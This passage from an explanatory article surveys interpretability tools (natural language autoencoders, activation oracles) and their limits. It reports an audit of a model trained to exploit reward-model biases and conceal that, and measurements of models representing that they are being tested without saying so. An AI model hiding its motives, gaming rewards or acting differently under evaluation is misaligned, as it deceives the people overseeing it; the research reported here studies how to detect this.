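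Another of his team's findings depends on Qwen's vocabulary, which contains many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. After ambiguous sentences, puns and lines of poetry, the lens often showed tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to identify a pun or continue a rhyme, although removing their directions had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary. He suspects that English-language models have similar representations, but the lens can't show them if no single token expresses the phrase.

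## Natural language autoencoders, which describe a layer in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, so it isn't limited to concepts that have their own token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). As in a sparse autoencoder, one part encodes the activation and another rebuilds it, but in an NLA the encoding is text.

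### Three copies of one model

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target, which is the model under study, processes a text, and the researchers record its residual stream at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The verbalizer receives this vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and generates a description of it, without access to the text or the target's answer. The reconstructor receives only the description and estimates the original vector from it.

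The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the description has to convey only the vector's direction. Training minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h), \quad \hat{h} = \text{AR}(z)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, AV is the verbalizer, $z$ is the description it writes, AR is the reconstructor and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA gives an error of 0.30, the score is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.63.

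### Training through text

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is harder to train. Words can't change by a tiny amount, so there is no derivative to carry the error back through the text. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead. For one activation, the verbalizer might write four descriptions whose reconstructions have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average error is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with an error of 0.5 less likely.

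This objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this initial style. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the penalty discourages text that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand. The summaries also bring in Claude's assumptions about what models represent, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this creates unknown biases.

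The summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and use. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. One NLA can at least serve several related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in variance explained when an NLA is used on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model.

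### Editing a description to steer the model

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether a description reflects something the model uses. They edit the description, rebuild an activation from the original and edited versions, and steer the model with the difference between the two activations.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". Steering the model with the difference between the two versions produced the intended kind of rhyme only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent. The steering could also have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

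Another experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit didn't name the desired answer. This is better evidence of faithfulness, but the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

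### An audit for a planted motive

To test whether descriptions help with an investigation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it did.

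An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model. The agent could always prompt the target, but its access to the NLA, a sparse autoencoder and the training data varied between conditions. To succeed, its final report had to establish that the target had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had calibrated on 22 reports they graded by hand.

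Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, reports that auditors with the NLA but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The NLA mainly helped auditors connect the odd habits to their cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. It gave no benefit when auditors could search only the pretraining documents, because they found the fictional study almost immediately. When they could also search the data from later training stages, they mostly looked there, and the NLA raised their success rate. It therefore seems to help most when auditors don't find the revealing data by searching.

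"Without training data" applies only to the NLA's own training texts, which didn't include the fictional study. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had learned about the study, so a phrase like "known reward model biases" could come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the target's activation. However, NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so the description does seem to depend on the activation. A more direct check would be to give the verbalizer random vectors, much like the random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

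### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for cases in which a model represents that it is being tested without mentioning this in its answer. An NLA described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and a grading model flagged the response if any description referred to a test.

According to Anthropic, this happened in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

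Flagging a response because of one description in 50 could produce many false alarms. If each description had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 5% of responses would be wrongly flagged. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that chance errors don't explain the 26%. But the grader counted phrases such as "consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognize the format of a problem without representing that someone is testing it now.

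The researchers therefore checked whether the measure moves as expected. On all six evaluations where they tried steering, the rate rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where they tried it, though some differences were within noise.

The measure also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons, not as estimates of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

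### Good reconstructions with invented details

The main weakness of NLAs is that the reconstructor can rebuild the activation well from a description that contains false claims. For example, if a text is about Korean history, the description might name a king the text never mentions. If the reconstructor produces almost the same vector with or without the name, training does little to remove it.

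Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common in the descriptions and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. For example, one description mentioned a particular set of Korean royal records, but the text was about Korean records and not that set.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, replaced them one at a time with false alternatives, and rebuilt the activation from each edited description. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05.

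A claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, so this doesn't mean that 98% of the claims were false. Dingeto also calls the figure a lower bound, because his test often misses information that is present. But a high score gives little support to any single detail. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, while hiding their content words ruined it, so the score mostly reflects the gist.

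*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap by using the reconstructor to compare descriptions. The correct description came closer to the activation than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it came closer than fluent descriptions with one false claim added only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that second result is not clearly better than guessing. The test may be harder than it should be, because it treats the NLA's own description as the true one, and that description can already contain errors.

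A verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto saw this in all five standard runs with small artificial models. When he substituted a separately trained reconstructor, most of the false wording lost its effect. The larger NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French or shuffling their points worsened reconstruction only slightly.

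### Checks on a description

An invented quotation is easy to catch by checking the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also place more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, since true claims recur more often than false ones. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets helps a little on average, but is too noisy to judge individual claims.

The researchers validated all of these checks on claims about the text, but an auditor usually wants to know what the model is doing with the text. A strong verbalizer might infer from an activation that the text is a difficult maths problem, then guess a plausible solution method that the target never used. The researchers therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions had mentioned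 Russian well before the answer began. This suggested faulty training data, and the researchers later found examples in which only the prompt had been translated.

To remedy this, Dingeto trains the target model so that linear probes can read chosen content from its activations. Probes can then be used to check the description. In Pythia-160M, this training raised the AUROC for distinguishing true claims and false ones from 0.82 to 0.96. But the method requires further training of the target model and only works for content chosen in advance.

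### Fewer false claims, vaguer descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims in NLAs for Qwen3-8B by having a judge model reward accurate claims and penalize false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the judge mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. Using the judge only for the last 50 rounds made claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

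Their auditing tests also show that reconstruction is a poor guide to when to stop training. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen solved maths problems and when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces this information with details that are more useful for rebuilding the vector.

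The descriptions can still reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, an author's age group or a book's historical period from the descriptions than from the text. The verbalizer may have made some of these inferences itself, but its only input was the activations.

### Models that answer questions about activations

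NLAs write whatever helps rebuild the activation, so a researcher can't ask them about a particular property. LatentQA, an earlier method, trains a second model to answer questions about a target model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes each training example as an activation, a question and an answer. For example, researchers might tell the target model to act as a pirate, record its activations, and train the second model to answer "What role is the assistant playing?" with "a pirate".

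In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks. The models could answer some kinds of questions that they weren't trained on, and they matched or beat earlier methods on auditing benchmarks.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports much weaker results on new tasks with Qwen3 models. A judge rated 49.4% of answers in one test as vague. In a small test of whether the user's opinion had influenced an answer, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but that score is probably too high because the researchers tested the probe on its own training data.

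About 600,000 of the oracle's roughly one million training examples involve identifying nearby words. The oracle can therefore answer many questions by recovering the text, which the researcher already has. To control for this, the critics used 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared both when a problem was complete and when necessary information was missing. Because the words were identical, the oracle could tell the two situations apart only from the activations. It gave both situations the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases.

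An oracle can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the activations. On some topics censored in China, one oracle revealed more without activations than with them. It did better at detecting weak steering, and detected a "pirate" direction before the generated text had visibly changed.

The question itself can prompt an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten points, so they give more weight to unprompted descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead uses one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and another to answer questions using only that reconstruction. This makes it easier to see where an error arose, but even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show what the target model was doing with the text.

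### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether these tools help explain ordinary behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

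The agent's predictions were no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. This held for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and for agents based on models from three companies. The tools improved some predictions, but their misleading outputs cancelled out the gains.

The hidden-motive audit may have suited NLAs better because the target had been trained to conceal the explanation. In ordinary conversations, much of the useful evidence is already in the text. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but seldom connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.
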